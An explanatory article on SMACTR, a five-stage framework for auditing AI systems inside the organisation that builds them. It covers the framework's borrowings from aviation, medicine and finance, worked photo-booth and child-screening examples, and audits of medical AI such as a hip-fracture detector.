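# SMACTR: a five-stage framework for auditing AI systems inside the organisation that builds them

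## Where the framework comes from and what it borrows from aviation, medicine and finance

SMACTR is a procedure for auditing an artificial intelligence (AI) system inside the organisation that builds it. The name stands for its five stages: Scoping, Mapping, Artifact Collection, Testing and Reflection. An artifact is a document that a stage requires or produces. The organisation's own auditors carry out the stages before the system launches, and they judge it against the organisation's AI principles, the ethical commitments it has declared.

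Raji, Smart and colleagues introduced SMACTR in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, a paper presented at a conference in Barcelona in 2020. Inioluwa Deborah Raji was then a fellow at the Partnership on AI, whose partners included Google, and the other eight authors worked at Google.

Raji and colleagues started from the fact that outsiders kept finding harm in AI products already in use. One of the nine, Timnit Gebru, had co-written *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial systems that classify a person's gender from a photograph. The systems misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, while the highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%. Two existing image sets for testing face analysis consisted of 79.6% and 86.2% lighter-skinned people, so a developer who relied on them could have measured high accuracy and missed the gap. Raji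 and colleagues wanted developers to find such problems before launch. They observed that practitioners still struggled to do so, and that once a system is in use, its faults can be hard or impossible to trace to their source.

Raji and colleagues define accountability as being answerable for a system, its behaviour and its effects. An algorithm is not a moral or legal agent, so the organisation has to answer for it. Employees run internal audits, also called first-party audits. Outsiders run external audits, which are third-party audits if the auditors also have no contract with the organisation. External auditors can often see only a system's outputs, because companies guard training data and unfinished models as trade secrets. Internal auditors can examine all of these and advise management to drop a project before it hurts anyone, but Raji and colleagues concede that these auditors share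 their employer's interests.

Software companies already test their products for reliability, but Raji and colleagues argue that an AI system can pass every engineering test and still break the company's ethical commitments, just as a power plant can run without a fault and still pollute. They looked to aviation, medicine and finance, which have long experience of auditing, for a way to check those commitments.

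### Aviation: checklists, traceability and failure analysis

Raji and colleagues cite a rate of one accident per two million commercial flights, and the probability that a critical aircraft system fails must be below one in a billion per hour of use. Checklists are the simplest tool behind that record. They remind designers of awkward cases and past failures, but people can tick them without thinking, so Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions and recommend asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk. SMACTR adapts the checklist into an inventory of documents, which the auditors complete during the Artifact Collection stage.

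Traceability means that an auditor can follow each requirement back to its source and forward to the part of the design that meets it. If a product must work equally well for customers of every age, they should be able to see who asked for that, which data the team chose as a result and which test confirmed it. The equivalent in SMACTR is the trail of documents from each stage.

The third tool is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a systematic list of the ways a design can fail, with the cause, effect and priority of each. The US military developed it in the 1940s, according to ASQ's *FMEA*, a guide for quality managers. A team drawn from several departments writes down what each part of the product or process is supposed to do. For each function the team members ask how it could fail, what would follow, what would cause it and which existing check would catch it. Then they score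 the answers. Raji and colleagues leave the format open, but the usual score is the risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Each factor usually runs from 1 to 10, so the product lies between 1 and 1,000. Severity rises with the damage a failure would do, and occurrence rises with its likelihood. The detection score rises as the failure gets harder to catch, so a 10 means existing checks would almost certainly miss it. Here is an invented example for a bank's app that compares a customer's face with the photograph on an identity card.

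| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects darker-skinned customers more often | 7 | 6 | 8 | 336 |
| Accepts a stranger's face | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| Takes half a minute to answer | 4 | 10 | 2 | 80 |

The team would start with the unequal rejections. But the app being slow gets the same number as the app letting a thief into an account, which is hard to defend. The scores are ranks, but multiplying them treats them as measurements. Raising severity from 1 to 2 doubles the result, while raising it from 9 to 10 increases it by a ninth.

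The car industry has been moving away from using the risk priority number this way. SAE International played down fixed cut-offs in an earlier edition of its FMEA standard. In 2019 the American and German industry associations dropped the number from their joint handbook and replaced it with a table that assigns one of three action priorities to each combination of scores (Bioprocess Online, *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*). SAE International (2021) then added the same method to its own standard. An audit team starting now would do well to use such a table, or at least to review every high-severity failure regardless of its risk priority number.

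SMACTR auditors begin the FMEA during the Mapping stage, use it to choose their tests, and revise it based on the results. Raji and colleagues knew of no one who had yet applied the method to ethical risks in AI products at production scale.

### Medical devices: intended use and the design file

US law requires medical device makers to maintain design controls. These are documented procedures for making sure that the finished device fits its purpose and that its makers have foreseen its risks and reduced them as far as reasonably practicable.

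The law regulates a medical device more or less strictly depending on its intended use, meaning its stated purpose, users and setting. Raji and colleagues compare a tongue depressor, which is in the lowest risk class, with a deep brain implant, which is in the highest. A tongue depressor is a plain piece of wood that differs from an ice lolly stick only in its stated purpose. Likewise, an algorithm that recognises shapes in images carries far more risk when it is used to find tumours than when it is used to find cats. Checking the algorithm's accuracy is therefore not enough to judge its risk. In Scoping, the first stage of SMACTR, auditors review the intended use before they examine the system itself.

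The design history file records how a medical device was developed, including the design inputs and outputs, reviews, verification and validation, transfer to production and every later change. It also contains a risk analysis, which the manufacturer has to update as new hazards appear. Raji and colleagues propose an algorithmic version of the file, which auditors use to write their final report during the Reflection stage. Current US rules have "design and development files" in place of the design history file, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Issues Technical Amendments to Align Device Regulations With the New QMSR*.

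Medicine also supplied the idea of structural vulnerability, which is the exposure to illness and poor treatment that comes from a person's place in society, for instance from a lack of money, knowledge, power or social support. *Perceived structural vulnerabilities among detained noncitizen immigrants in Minnesota* describes an assessment tool that Bourgois and colleagues built for health workers to record it. Raji and colleagues argue that AI needs a similar assessment, because a system that applies the same rule to everyone can still do the most harm to people who are already disadvantaged. The closest equivalent in SMACTR is the social impact assessment in the Scoping stage.

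### Finance: access to people and records

In the 1950s, financial auditors still worked by hand and audited "around" the computer. Companies built controls into the accounting systems themselves only after the Equity Funding scandal of the 1970s and new legislation pushed them to do so. AI auditors who see only a model's outputs are in much the same position as the auditors of the 1950s.

Raji and colleagues borrowed the modern internal auditor's access to records and people. An internal financial auditor can typically see any record and question any person the audit requires, including those at outside suppliers. SMACTR applies this access in the interviews and fieldwork of the Mapping stage and in the right to demand missing documents during Artifact Collection. The professional standards they cite have since changed. The Institute of Internal Auditors issued new ones that took effect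 on 9 January 2025, according to Grant Thornton's *New Global Internal Audit Standards*.

### Is disaster inevitable?

Raji and colleagues also draw a mathematical lesson from aviation. They argue that the safety of a complex system depends on the sum of many tiny risks. If that sum grows without bound, the probability of catastrophe goes to one, so disaster becomes inevitable without constant work on safety. They base this on the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, two theorems about infinite sequences of events.

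If the probabilities of serious failure across a company's successive launches add up to a finite total, the probability of infinitely many failures is 0. If the total is infinite and the launches are independent, the probability of infinitely many failures is 1.

If each launch carries an independent 0.1% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure in n launches is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% for 100 launches, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99% for 5,000. But if the company learns from each launch and halves the risk every time, from 0.1% to 0.05% to 0.025% and so on, the risks add up to less than 0.2%, however many launches there are. The chance of at least one failure can't exceed that sum, so disaster remains very unlikely.

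Risk can also fall too slowly to prevent an eventual failure. If the nth launch carries a risk of 0.1% divided by n, the total of these risks still grows without bound, so if the launches are independent, one is certain to fail eventually. But the chance of a failure in the first 1,000 launches is only about 0.75%, so this eventual certainty may matter little to a real company.

Independence matters just as much. Imagine that all the products run on one underlying model, which has a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw that would bring down every one of them. The sum of the risks again grows without bound, but the chance of ever seeing a failure stays at 0.1%. (If it comes, it comes everywhere at once.)

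The claim therefore needs two conditions. The sum of the risks across launches must grow without bound, which means that the risk must not fall too fast from launch to launch, and the launches must be independent, or nearly so. Raji and colleagues state only the first. Both conditions seem plausible for a company that keeps entering new fields with new systems, but less so for one that reissues the same product with small repairs. In either case, a single clean audit is little evidence about the launches that follow it.

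### Where the analogies are weak

Aircraft and medical device makers write down their requirements and verify the design against them. Although they now also use some faster methods, they still document their work. AI teams work in short cycles, so the model an auditor examined last week may no longer be the one about to launch. Often nobody wrote down the requirements, so auditors can't trace the system back to them and have to reconstruct the missing documents with the engineers.

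FMEA involves breaking a system into parts and examining how each can fail, which is hard to do with the models themselves. Training mixes data sources together, so changing one source can alter the model's behaviour anywhere. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) go further in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They write that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, whereas the most advanced AI systems have general abilities and work in open-ended surroundings. Their paper covers catastrophic risk and expressly excludes bias, but an auditor listing the social harms of a general-purpose chatbot faces the same difficulty.

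Aviation has a one-in-a-billion threshold for acceptable risk, but AI has no equivalent. If a classifier works less well for one group than for another, there is no agreed standard for how close the two error rates must be before the product may launch. Raji and colleagues raise this problem and suggest only that the field might develop such thresholds. A product team can use an FMEA to rank failures by priority, but not to determine whether the remaining ones are tolerable.

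Perhaps the most serious gap is that SMACTR borrows the documentation used in medical device regulation but has no regulator to inspect it. A device maker's internal auditor knows that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may come to inspect. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*, in force since 2 February 2026, gives inspectors access to internal audit reports, which the old rules had exempted from review. Since SMACTR was published, laws and international commitments have begun to call for risk assessments from developers of the most advanced AI, but Jackson and colleagues find that these laws and commitments leave the method largely undefined.

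### What practitioners made of the safety methods

Andrew Smart, joint lead author of the SMACTR paper with Raji, later worked on a study of whether people in the industry would want tools of this kind. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies between June and August 2022. The 11 researchers, 9 analysts or advisers, 8 managers and 2 engineers all had experience of assessing machine-learning systems for social and ethical risks. In interviews that mostly lasted about an hour, the interviewer asked about current practice, then presented FMEA, using a car tyre as the example, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), using a new surgical technique. Each presentation took about five minutes and was followed by ten minutes of discussion, and the order of the two methods alternated.

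STPA starts from the losses that stakeholders want to avoid. Analysts diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback returns, then ask how each control action could cause harm, for instance by being missing, wrong or late. They don't assign likelihoods. STPA comes from Nancy Leveson's work on system safety, which also influenced SMACTR, although Raji and colleagues chose FMEA as their working tool.

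The practitioners strongly agreed that FMEA and STPA would bring useful structure to their work, but they had objections to both. FMEA gave them no systematic way to think about how people interact with a system, and some doubted that a large model could be divided into functions. They also asked whether to count harm to the company or to the public under "effect". One researcher, speaking of risk assessment in general, said that one often cannot tell whether a future harm is 10% or 90% likely, which would make FMEA's occurrence score hard to assign. STPA took better account of people and institutions, but it looked harder to learn, and some feared that its diagrams would distort social relations. Participants questioned how either method would handle a model with no defined use or a great many uses. A product manager found both "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies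 would have to change roles and incentives first.

These are first impressions from people without training in safety engineering, most of whom work at large companies and in North America. Rismani and colleagues report themes but not how many people held each view. The study is decent evidence that practitioners would welcome the methods, but it provides no evidence that the methods find harms.

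*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study, applied FMEA and STPA to an image generator for artists at three points: the preparation of training data, the combination of the model with its filters, and the artist's use of the product. FMEA yielded 22, 14 and 11 failure modes respectively, and STPA yielded 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions. Of the 22 failure modes in data preparation, 12 had clear social or ethical implications. In one of them, a filter meant to remove foreign words also deletes new English words used by particular social groups, so the product works badly for artists from those groups. STPA also revealed a fault in the organisation itself, where the ethics team may deliver its filtering requirements too late for the product team to act on them.

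Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, which is little time compared with a product launch. But the researchers did the analyses themselves and could not check how many failures they had missed. This second study is the better source for the scoring, because the interview paper prints the detection scale backwards, which would move the failures that are easiest to catch to the top of the list.

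Later work has divided over whether to build on STPA or FMEA. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) uses STPA, because a comparison on image generators showed it to be the more structured way of finding sources of harm, including those in a company's own development process. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that STPA is laborious and needs experts. The method is still used mainly in safety-critical fields such as aviation. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) instead adapts FMEA to AI, covering failures in data, models, tools and human organisation, as well as faulty planning by AI agents and breakdowns in communication between them.

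## How to carry out the five stages

Raji and colleagues explain the stages through an invented consultancy, Company X, which builds AI systems for clients. It has five stated AI principles: transparency; justice, fairness and non-discrimination; safety and non-maleficence (doing no harm); responsibility and accountability; and privacy. Company X tries SMACTR on two projects. One client, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants photo booths that take the picture when the customer smiles. The other wants a tool that screens for child abuse, similar to real tools that researchers have studied at length. Raji and colleagues also published filled-in templates for most of the smile detector's documents, which a team new to auditing can copy.

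### Scoping

The auditors begin by asking what the system is for, whom it could affect and which principles it has to meet. They work mainly from documents rather than the system itself. The product team provides the requirements document, which sets out what the client wants. The product team and the engineers also confirm the AI principles in writing. The auditors then list the intended uses and look for similar products, in the company or elsewhere, to learn what went wrong with them.

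In the scoping stage, the auditors write a social impact assessment and an ethical review. The assessment covers how the system might affect people's health, property, rights and communities, and how severe each harm would be in this setting. The review uses the assessment to judge whether the project fits the organisation's principles. Raji and colleagues want the review to involve an internal board, as in medical research. They also want it to include independent experts and members of marginalised groups, because people with different experiences are more likely to spot assumptions that developers have built into a system without noticing. They suggest asking reviewers whether they might later regret their first verdict.

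The photo booth seems to need little of this, since the worst outcome is a customer who feels annoyed or left out. An error by the screening tool could lead to a child's death or separate a child from their family. An agency can also build the tool into its work in many ways. A score that a caseworker reads alongside the file carries different risks from a score that opens an investigation automatically.

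Scoping goes wrong when the auditors take the client's description of the product as a full account of its use. A shop could use the same smile detector to rate how friendly its staff are, and nobody will test for that use unless someone raises the possibility during scoping.

### Mapping

Next, still without running tests, the auditors find out how the system is built, who made which decisions and how it could fail. They draw up a stakeholder map of everyone involved and what each person contributed, so that they know whom to question later. They also gather a map of the development process, an overview of the engineering and any documents from earlier versions. Then they interview the engineers and others close to the work, and write up what they find.

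Auditors should use the interviews to find out what the project's own measurements leave out. For instance, somebody on the team has already decided, perhaps without noticing, whether missed cases matter more than false alarms. This is a value judgment, and a single accuracy figure can hide it. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), a model that looks for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays was right 87% of the time but caught only 47% of the enlarged hearts.

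The time this takes varies widely. For the hazard analyses in *From Silos to Systems*, the lead author met two researchers monthly for eight months to understand an insulin-dosing system. For image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop for 15 people. For a system that warns of infection in premature babies, she relied on one preliminary meeting and a published paper. Those were research projects, but an auditor with two weeks before launch should expect to learn less than one with months.

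The auditors also start the FMEA here, with the engineers' help. For the booth, the first entries concern people who don't smile in the expected way: some autistic people, people from cultures where it isn't customary to smile in formal photographs, and anyone who wants a serious portrait. The booth's design excludes them no matter how accurate the detector is.

Another entry might be that the booth fails to take the picture when a customer does smile. The effect is that the customer pays for nothing. The likely cause is that the training data contained few faces like the customer's, and the only existing check is an accuracy test on all faces together. On the FMEA's ten-point scales, the team might give this failure a severity of 4 and guess an occurrence of 3. These scores and the later changes to them are illustrative.

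The FMEA for the screening tool shows that both false alarms and missed cases threaten the safety principle. False alarms overwhelm the staff and may break up families that could have recovered, while a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. Lowering the score at which the agency acts reduces missed cases but adds false alarms. The agency therefore has to explain how it weighs one against the other, and should do so before anyone sees test results.

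Auditors can easily map the process described in the manual instead of the one people actually follow. In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026), the analysts had staff confirm the process map before they looked for hazards, and SMACTR auditors could add the same step with little extra work. Auditors can also miss failures that arise between parts. For example, a detector that works on well-lit photographs of celebrities may fail on images from a camera in a dim booth, even if the camera itself works.

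### Artifact Collection

Before testing, the auditors make a checklist of the documents the development process should have produced and check that they have them. Ideally, the product team has been writing these documents throughout development, especially the model cards and datasheets.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a one- or two-page record of a trained model. The card covers who built the model and when, its intended and unsuitable uses, the training and test data, the choice of measurements, and the ethical concerns and known limits. It also breaks down the results by group and by combinations of groups, such as older women, because the averages for women and for older people can both hide a problem that affects older women.

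Mitchell and colleagues' first example was a model card for a smile detector, which Raji and colleagues reuse for the photo booth. The model was more likely to miss men's smiles than women's. When it labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. Mitchell and colleagues intended the model for light-hearted uses, particularly with younger people, and warned against using it to judge emotion because the people who labelled the photographs had gone by appearance alone. They could not test for differences by race or skin type because they had no data on either.

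A datasheet does the same job for a dataset. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and recommended uses. The datasheet covers the dataset's purpose, contents, collection and labelling methods, suitable uses, distribution and maintenance. If the data concern people, it also records whether they knew about the collection. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding a few questions about security. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that companies admit a training dataset to their registry only if it has a datasheet.

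The smile detector learned from CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities. According to Raji and colleagues, 58.1% of the faces are female and 42% male, and 77.8% are aged 45 or under. The study they cite, *Diversity in Faces* by Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019), lists 85.8% as lighter-skinned and 14.2% as darker-skinned. Raji and colleagues report the reverse, but they evidently swapped the labels, since a darker-skinned majority would be surprising in a set of celebrity photographs.

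Another study, *Fairness GAN* (2018), supports this. Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues judged the skin type of each of the 10,177 celebrities in CelebA from one photograph, then published the error rates of three versions of a classifier on darker faces, lighter faces and all faces together. The overall rate is a weighted average of the other two, so the published rates imply that lighter-skinned faces made up roughly 78% to 85% of the test images.

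Raji and colleagues recommend adding photographs of the groups that CelebA underrepresents. Because the printed figures are swapped, a team that trusted them would collect more lighter-skinned faces and make the imbalance worse.

CelebA records no ages, only whether a face looks young. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that 77.9% of the training images have that label, so the 77.8% figure for "aged 45 or under" is probably based on the same label. According to a description that Sattigeri and colleagues quote, the labels were applied by 50 paid workers aged 20 to 30 from mainland China. The gender labels also record how a face looked to a stranger, as *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) points out. A careful datasheet would mention all of this.

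If documents are missing, the auditors may write them or require the product team to do so. Documents written after the fact rely on memory, and their writers know what the auditors hope to read. It helps to date each document, name its writer and put "unknown" where nobody knows.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists the dead ends reached in an audit of the platform from outside, with only part of its code and no engineers to question. Internal auditors would benefit from keeping a similar list. They can report it as a finding if nobody in the company can explain where the training data came from.

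Raji and colleagues don't describe a datasheet for the screening tool, but it would have to give the source of the records of past cases. An agency's files cover only the families that came to its attention, and many children suffer abuse that no agency hears about. A model trained on those files may learn to predict which children are reported rather than which are abused.

The most common mistake at this stage is probably to treat a complete checklist as proof that the documents are correct. The CelebA figures would have passed any completeness check, but tracing a few numbers back to their sources would have caught the error.

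### Testing

In the testing stage, the auditors check whether the system breaks the principles in practice, starting with the failures ranked highest in the FMEA. Much of the work is adversarial testing, which means trying inputs chosen to make the system fail in the ways predicted in the FMEA.

For the smile detector, the auditors might photograph the same person with a broad smile, a closed-mouth smile and a grimace, then repeat the series in dim light. For the screening tool, they could write pairs of family profiles that differ only in race or income, or in something correlated with either, such as neighbourhood. If the two scores in a pair differ, the model may have learned a biased association.

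The auditors write up the results and update the FMEA. Suppose, again with invented figures, they find that the booth misses 5% of smiles among lighter-skinned customers and 15% among darker-skinned ones. They would raise the occurrence score for missed smiles from 3 to 6 and note that the failure affects darker-skinned customers more often.

They also draw up the ethical risk analysis chart, which rates the risk of each failure as high, mid or low based on its likelihood and severity. They judge severity from the social impact assessment and the interviews. Raji and colleagues put failures that are both likely and dangerous at the top but give no rule for the rest, so the auditors need to choose one before they see the results. In the chart below, a risk is high if one factor is high and the other is at least mid. It is low if one factor is low and the other is no more than mid. Everything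 else is mid. The rule and all the ratings are illustrative.

| Risk from the photo booth | Principle | Likelihood | Severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses darker-skinned customers' smiles more often | Fairness | High | Mid | High |
| Shuts out customers who don't smile for photographs | Fairness | High | Mid | High |
| Stores face images without clear consent | Privacy | Mid | High | High |
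| Owner uses smiles to judge customers' mood | Transparency | Mid | Mid | Mid |
| Photographs older men who aren't smiling | Fairness | Mid | Low | Low |

Under the same rule, the auditors would give only a mid rating to a rare error by the screening tool that led to a child's death. For a system like that, they should rate every failure of the highest severity as high, however rare.

Raji and colleagues estimate the likelihood of failures from how often they occur during adversarial testing. This is a problem because testers chose those inputs expecting them to cause trouble. If the booth fails on 40 of 100 awkward photographs, the auditors learn little about how often it will fail on a Saturday afternoon in a shopping centre. Adversarial tests are good for discovering failures, but to estimate how common they are, the auditors need a sample that resembles the people who will use the system,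 with enough members of each group to compare.

Even then, auditors can only compare groups that somebody has labelled. In the chest X-ray study, the usual comparison by recorded characteristics showed only slight differences. The researchers then had an algorithm cluster similar images to find groups that nobody had thought to record. Auditors could do this with the booth's photographs, though they would still have to work out what the faces have in common in any cluster where the system performs poorly.

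### Reflection

In the last stage, the auditors compare the test results with the principles confirmed in Scoping and decide what to recommend. They also complete the FMEA as part of a final risk analysis. This analysis has to consider how people will really use the system, because designers have an idealised picture of their product. For example, a customer who gives the booth only a half-smile may think it is broken when nothing happens.

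The auditors and engineers write the mitigation plan together. Raji and colleagues suggest several changes to the photo booth:

- retrain the detector on more varied faces;
- treat a smile as a pose that suits a photograph, without assuming that the person is happy;
- leave the smile trigger off until the customer agrees on the screen to use it;
- explain how the booth stores face data.

Only the third of these is much help to people who don't smile, because more training data won't help the detector when there is no smile to detect. It assumes that the booth also has an ordinary button. With the button, a missed smile is a small nuisance, so the team can lower its severity score in the FMEA from 4 to 2. The occurrence score should stay at 6 until the engineers have retrained the model and the auditors have tested it again.

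The algorithmic design history file contains or references all the documents. A later reader should be able to use it to reconstruct the main decisions and see why the company thought the benefits outweighed the risks. The audit team summarises the file in a report that compares the findings with the principles. Once the team has made the changes, Company X can approve the photo booth.

For the screening tool, Raji and colleagues expect the company may put the project on hold or cancel it. It would first have to look further into whether anyone should build such a tool and whether its own team can carry out the mitigation plan. The booth's easy remedies aren't available here, because a family can't opt out of an investigation the way a customer can turn down the smile trigger and press a button instead.

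Each item in a mitigation plan needs a named owner and a deadline, or nobody has to carry it out. A more tempting mistake is to approve a retrained model based on tests of the old one. Mitchell and colleagues compared the first and fifth versions of a model that detects abusive comments. The first did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth treated different groups much more equally. Retraining can also make a model worse, so they want an updated model card with every release.

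### What the organisation still has to decide

Raji and colleagues wrote the procedure for a company that has already decided to audit a system, and they leave the choice of system to the company. They allow a lighter version of the audit but don't specify which parts to drop. It would be safer to put every product through a short Scoping stage and do the full audit only where that stage reveals a serious possible harm. If a company audited only the products that look dangerous, it would skip the photo booth and miss its problems of fairness and privacy.

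The company must also choose which measure to equalise across groups, then set its own threshold for how nearly equal the results have to be. Suppose the smile detector misses 10% of smiles in every group and wrongly reacts to 5% of unsmiling faces in every group. If half of the younger women in the test photographs are smiling, about 5% of the pictures it takes of them are mistakes. If only 30% of the older men are smiling, about 11% of the pictures it takes of them are mistakes. Whenever groups smile at different rates, an imperfect detector with equal error rates on smiling and unsmiling faces will have an unequal share of mistaken pictures. For the booth, the company should probably equalise the share of missed smiles, because that error leaves a customer without a picture. It should settle the measure and the permitted gap before testing, when nobody yet knows which choice would let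 the product pass.

Someone also needs the power to stop a launch. In the paper, the auditors present their findings, and they and the leadership can review the mitigation plan to inform the launch decision. Raji and colleagues don't specify who makes that decision, or what happens if the auditors object and the head of the product wants to go ahead. A company could let a high rating block the launch until a named executive outside the product team overrules it in writing, with the reasons kept in the design history file.

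The audit is hardest to do well when the company's principles are weak, because a vague principle is easy to satisfy and the final comparison leaves out any principle the company never adopted. None of Company X's five principles expressly gives people the right to challenge a decision about them. The screening tool could protect its data, make equally few errors for every group and be excellently documented, yet still give families no way to contest their scores. The board might raise this in the ethical review, since it can ask who will be affected and how. The company would then have to be willing to change its principles in the middle of an audit, which the procedure doesn't require.

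## Where the framework has been used and what the audits found

The best-documented audits based on SMACTR took place in medicine. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) adapted the framework for healthcare AI systems, with comments from Raji on their version. One member of the team had already tried it on a system that finds broken hips.

### What the medical version changed

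SMACTR auditors judge a system against the principles its maker has declared. Liu and colleagues reasoned that people who build medical AI mostly share the aims of better health and fairly distributed care. Their version of the Scoping stage therefore centres on statements of the system's intended use, as in SMACTR, and its intended impact, meaning what should improve if the system works. Developers state the intended use because regulators require it, but a hospital is better placed to state the intended impact, since two hospitals may buy the same product for different reasons. For the hip-fracture system, the intended impact included faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans.

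This task is narrower than SMACTR's original one. Liu and colleagues still want auditors to look for unequal performance between groups of patients, but their Scoping stage has no separate ethical review of whether the system should be built. The medical audits are therefore better evidence about SMACTR's stages and failure analysis than about auditing against a company's principles.

Liu and colleagues also expected many of the auditors to work for hospitals that had bought a system and couldn't alter it. A hospital that audits a supplier's product is carrying out an external audit, though not a third-party one, because it has a contract with the supplier. They divided the work accordingly:

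| Stage | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Defines the intended use | Checks that its own use matches, and defines the intended impact |
| Mapping | Lists risks known from the training data and earlier evidence | Maps the patient's path through care, before and after the AI |
| Artifact Collection | Supplies datasheets for the training and test data | Writes a datasheet for its own patients' data |
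| Testing | Analyses errors and subgroups, and runs adversarial tests | Does the same, with adversarial tests if possible |
| Reflection | Retrains the model, moves its threshold or changes the intended use | Adds human checks, restricts use or withdraws the system |

A hospital rarely sees a supplier's code or training data. Liu and colleagues think it can audit a model without them, because the errors a model makes on its training data often have little to do with those it makes in use. A datasheet and a way to run new cases through the model provide most of what the auditors need.

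A medical adaptation of SMACTR added two methods to the adversarial testing in the Testing stage. In exploratory error analysis, the auditors go through every known error, looking for shared features and for mistakes that would surprise a human expert. Subgroup testing compares results across types of patient or case.

Subgroup testing can expose a model that has learned the wrong thing. A common measure of a diagnostic model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. One model for detecting collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on patients with a chest drain and 0.77 on those without. It had learned to rely on the drain, which is a treatment for collapsed lungs, and so performed worse on patients who had not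 yet been treated.

For adversarial testing, Liu and colleagues suggest changing the input to see what misleads the model. Researchers who did this with a COVID-19 detector found that the left and right markers on a chest X-ray could mislead it, as could the position of the patient's shoulders.

The medical audit ends with a plan for the next one. The auditors keep the same scoring scales so that they can compare results, and the hospital can set in advance a minimum level of performance below which it immediately stops using the system.

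### The hip-fracture audit

In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022), Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues tested a model for detecting fractures at the top of the thigh bone. Most of them had built the model, using 45,786 X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who carried out the audit, also co-wrote the medical framework. The audit was internal, although the builders were academics.

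The main test used 400 other X-rays from the same hospital, half of them showing fractures. Five radiologists, three of them specialists in bones and joints, read the same images. The main comparison counted a radiologist's answer as a fracture only if it was definite, and the model's AUC was 0.994 against the radiologists' 0.969. When the researchers also counted "likely fracture, needs further imaging", the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985. They consider the stricter count closer to clinical practice.

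They then tried the model on 81 X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center in California. The AUC was high, at 0.980. But a hospital also needs an operating point, the score above which the model reports a fracture, and the one chosen in Adelaide worked badly at Stanford.

| X-rays | Operating point | Fractures found | Unbroken hips cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide: 200 fractures, 200 unbroken | 0.62 | 95.5% | 99.5% |
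| Stanford: 40 fractures, 41 unbroken | 0.62 | 75.0% | 100% |
| Stanford, after adjustment | 0.0001 | 97.4% | 87.8% |

The model ranked the Stanford fractures above nearly all the unbroken hips, so its AUC stayed high. But it scored 10 of the 40 fractures below the 0.62 cutoff and so missed them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded that the system would be clinically unusable at Stanford without a new operating point.

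Forty fractures is a small sample, but it is enough to show a problem. The 95% confidence interval for the share of fractures found at Stanford runs from about 60% to 86%, while the interval for Adelaide starts at about 92%, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The adjusted figures are less reliable because the researchers chose the new operating point on the same 81 images they used to measure its performance. A hospital would need to check it on new X-rays.

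For the FMEA, the auditor scored severity and occurrence from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant the failure could injure or kill someone and badly damage trust, while a 1 meant no injury and no need to intervene. An occurrence of 4 meant several times a day, and a 1 meant at most once in six months. The auditor dropped the detection score because staff would have struggled to notice most of the failures during their existing routine, so the scores would all have been similar. Leaving out a constant factor doesn't affect the ranking. But if the hospital later adds a second reader who catches most of the errors, the team will need to restore the detection score to show the improvement.

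The planned subgroup tests turned up little. The model did slightly worse on patients over 80, but so did the radiologists. The radiologists did better than the model in only one listed subgroup, subtle fractures, with an AUC of 0.982 against 0.964. Subtle fractures are the main reason doctors miss broken hips on a first X-ray, but the test included only nine. The researchers had no data on race or ethnicity, so they couldn't compare patients on either.

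The exploratory error analysis produced more surprising results. A radiologist reviewed all ten errors the model had made on the 400 X-rays. One was a missed fracture so badly displaced that a doctor would be unlikely to miss it. The subgroup figures had not revealed this error, since the model's AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. As at Stanford, the model had missed a case despite ranking cases well.

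The radiologist also noticed that several errors involved abnormal bones. The team went back through all 400 images and found six with severe deformities of the hip joint or signs of Paget's disease, which disturbs the normal renewal of bone. The model was wrong on 50% of them, compared with 2.5% overall.

The 50% error rate comes from three errors in six X-rays. From the published counts, these appear to be two missed fractures and one false alarm. With so few images, the true error rate for such patients could plausibly be anywhere between about 12% and 88%. If the ten errors had fallen at random across the 400 images, the chance of three or more landing in a given group of six would be about 1 in 4,600. But the team picked this group after seeing the errors, and with enough possible groupings some will look bad by luck, so that figure overstates the evidence. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues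 accept that the finding isn't statistically robust and present it as something to investigate further. It justifies collecting more X-rays of abnormal hips, but it isn't a reliable basis for telling a patient with Paget's disease how often the model fails.

The proposed remedy for false alarms on deformed hips was to keep watching for them and, if the problem proved real, exclude such hips from the model's intended use. Exclusion would work only if somebody could spot the deformity before the model processed the image. The researchers planned to test the model next in a randomised trial.

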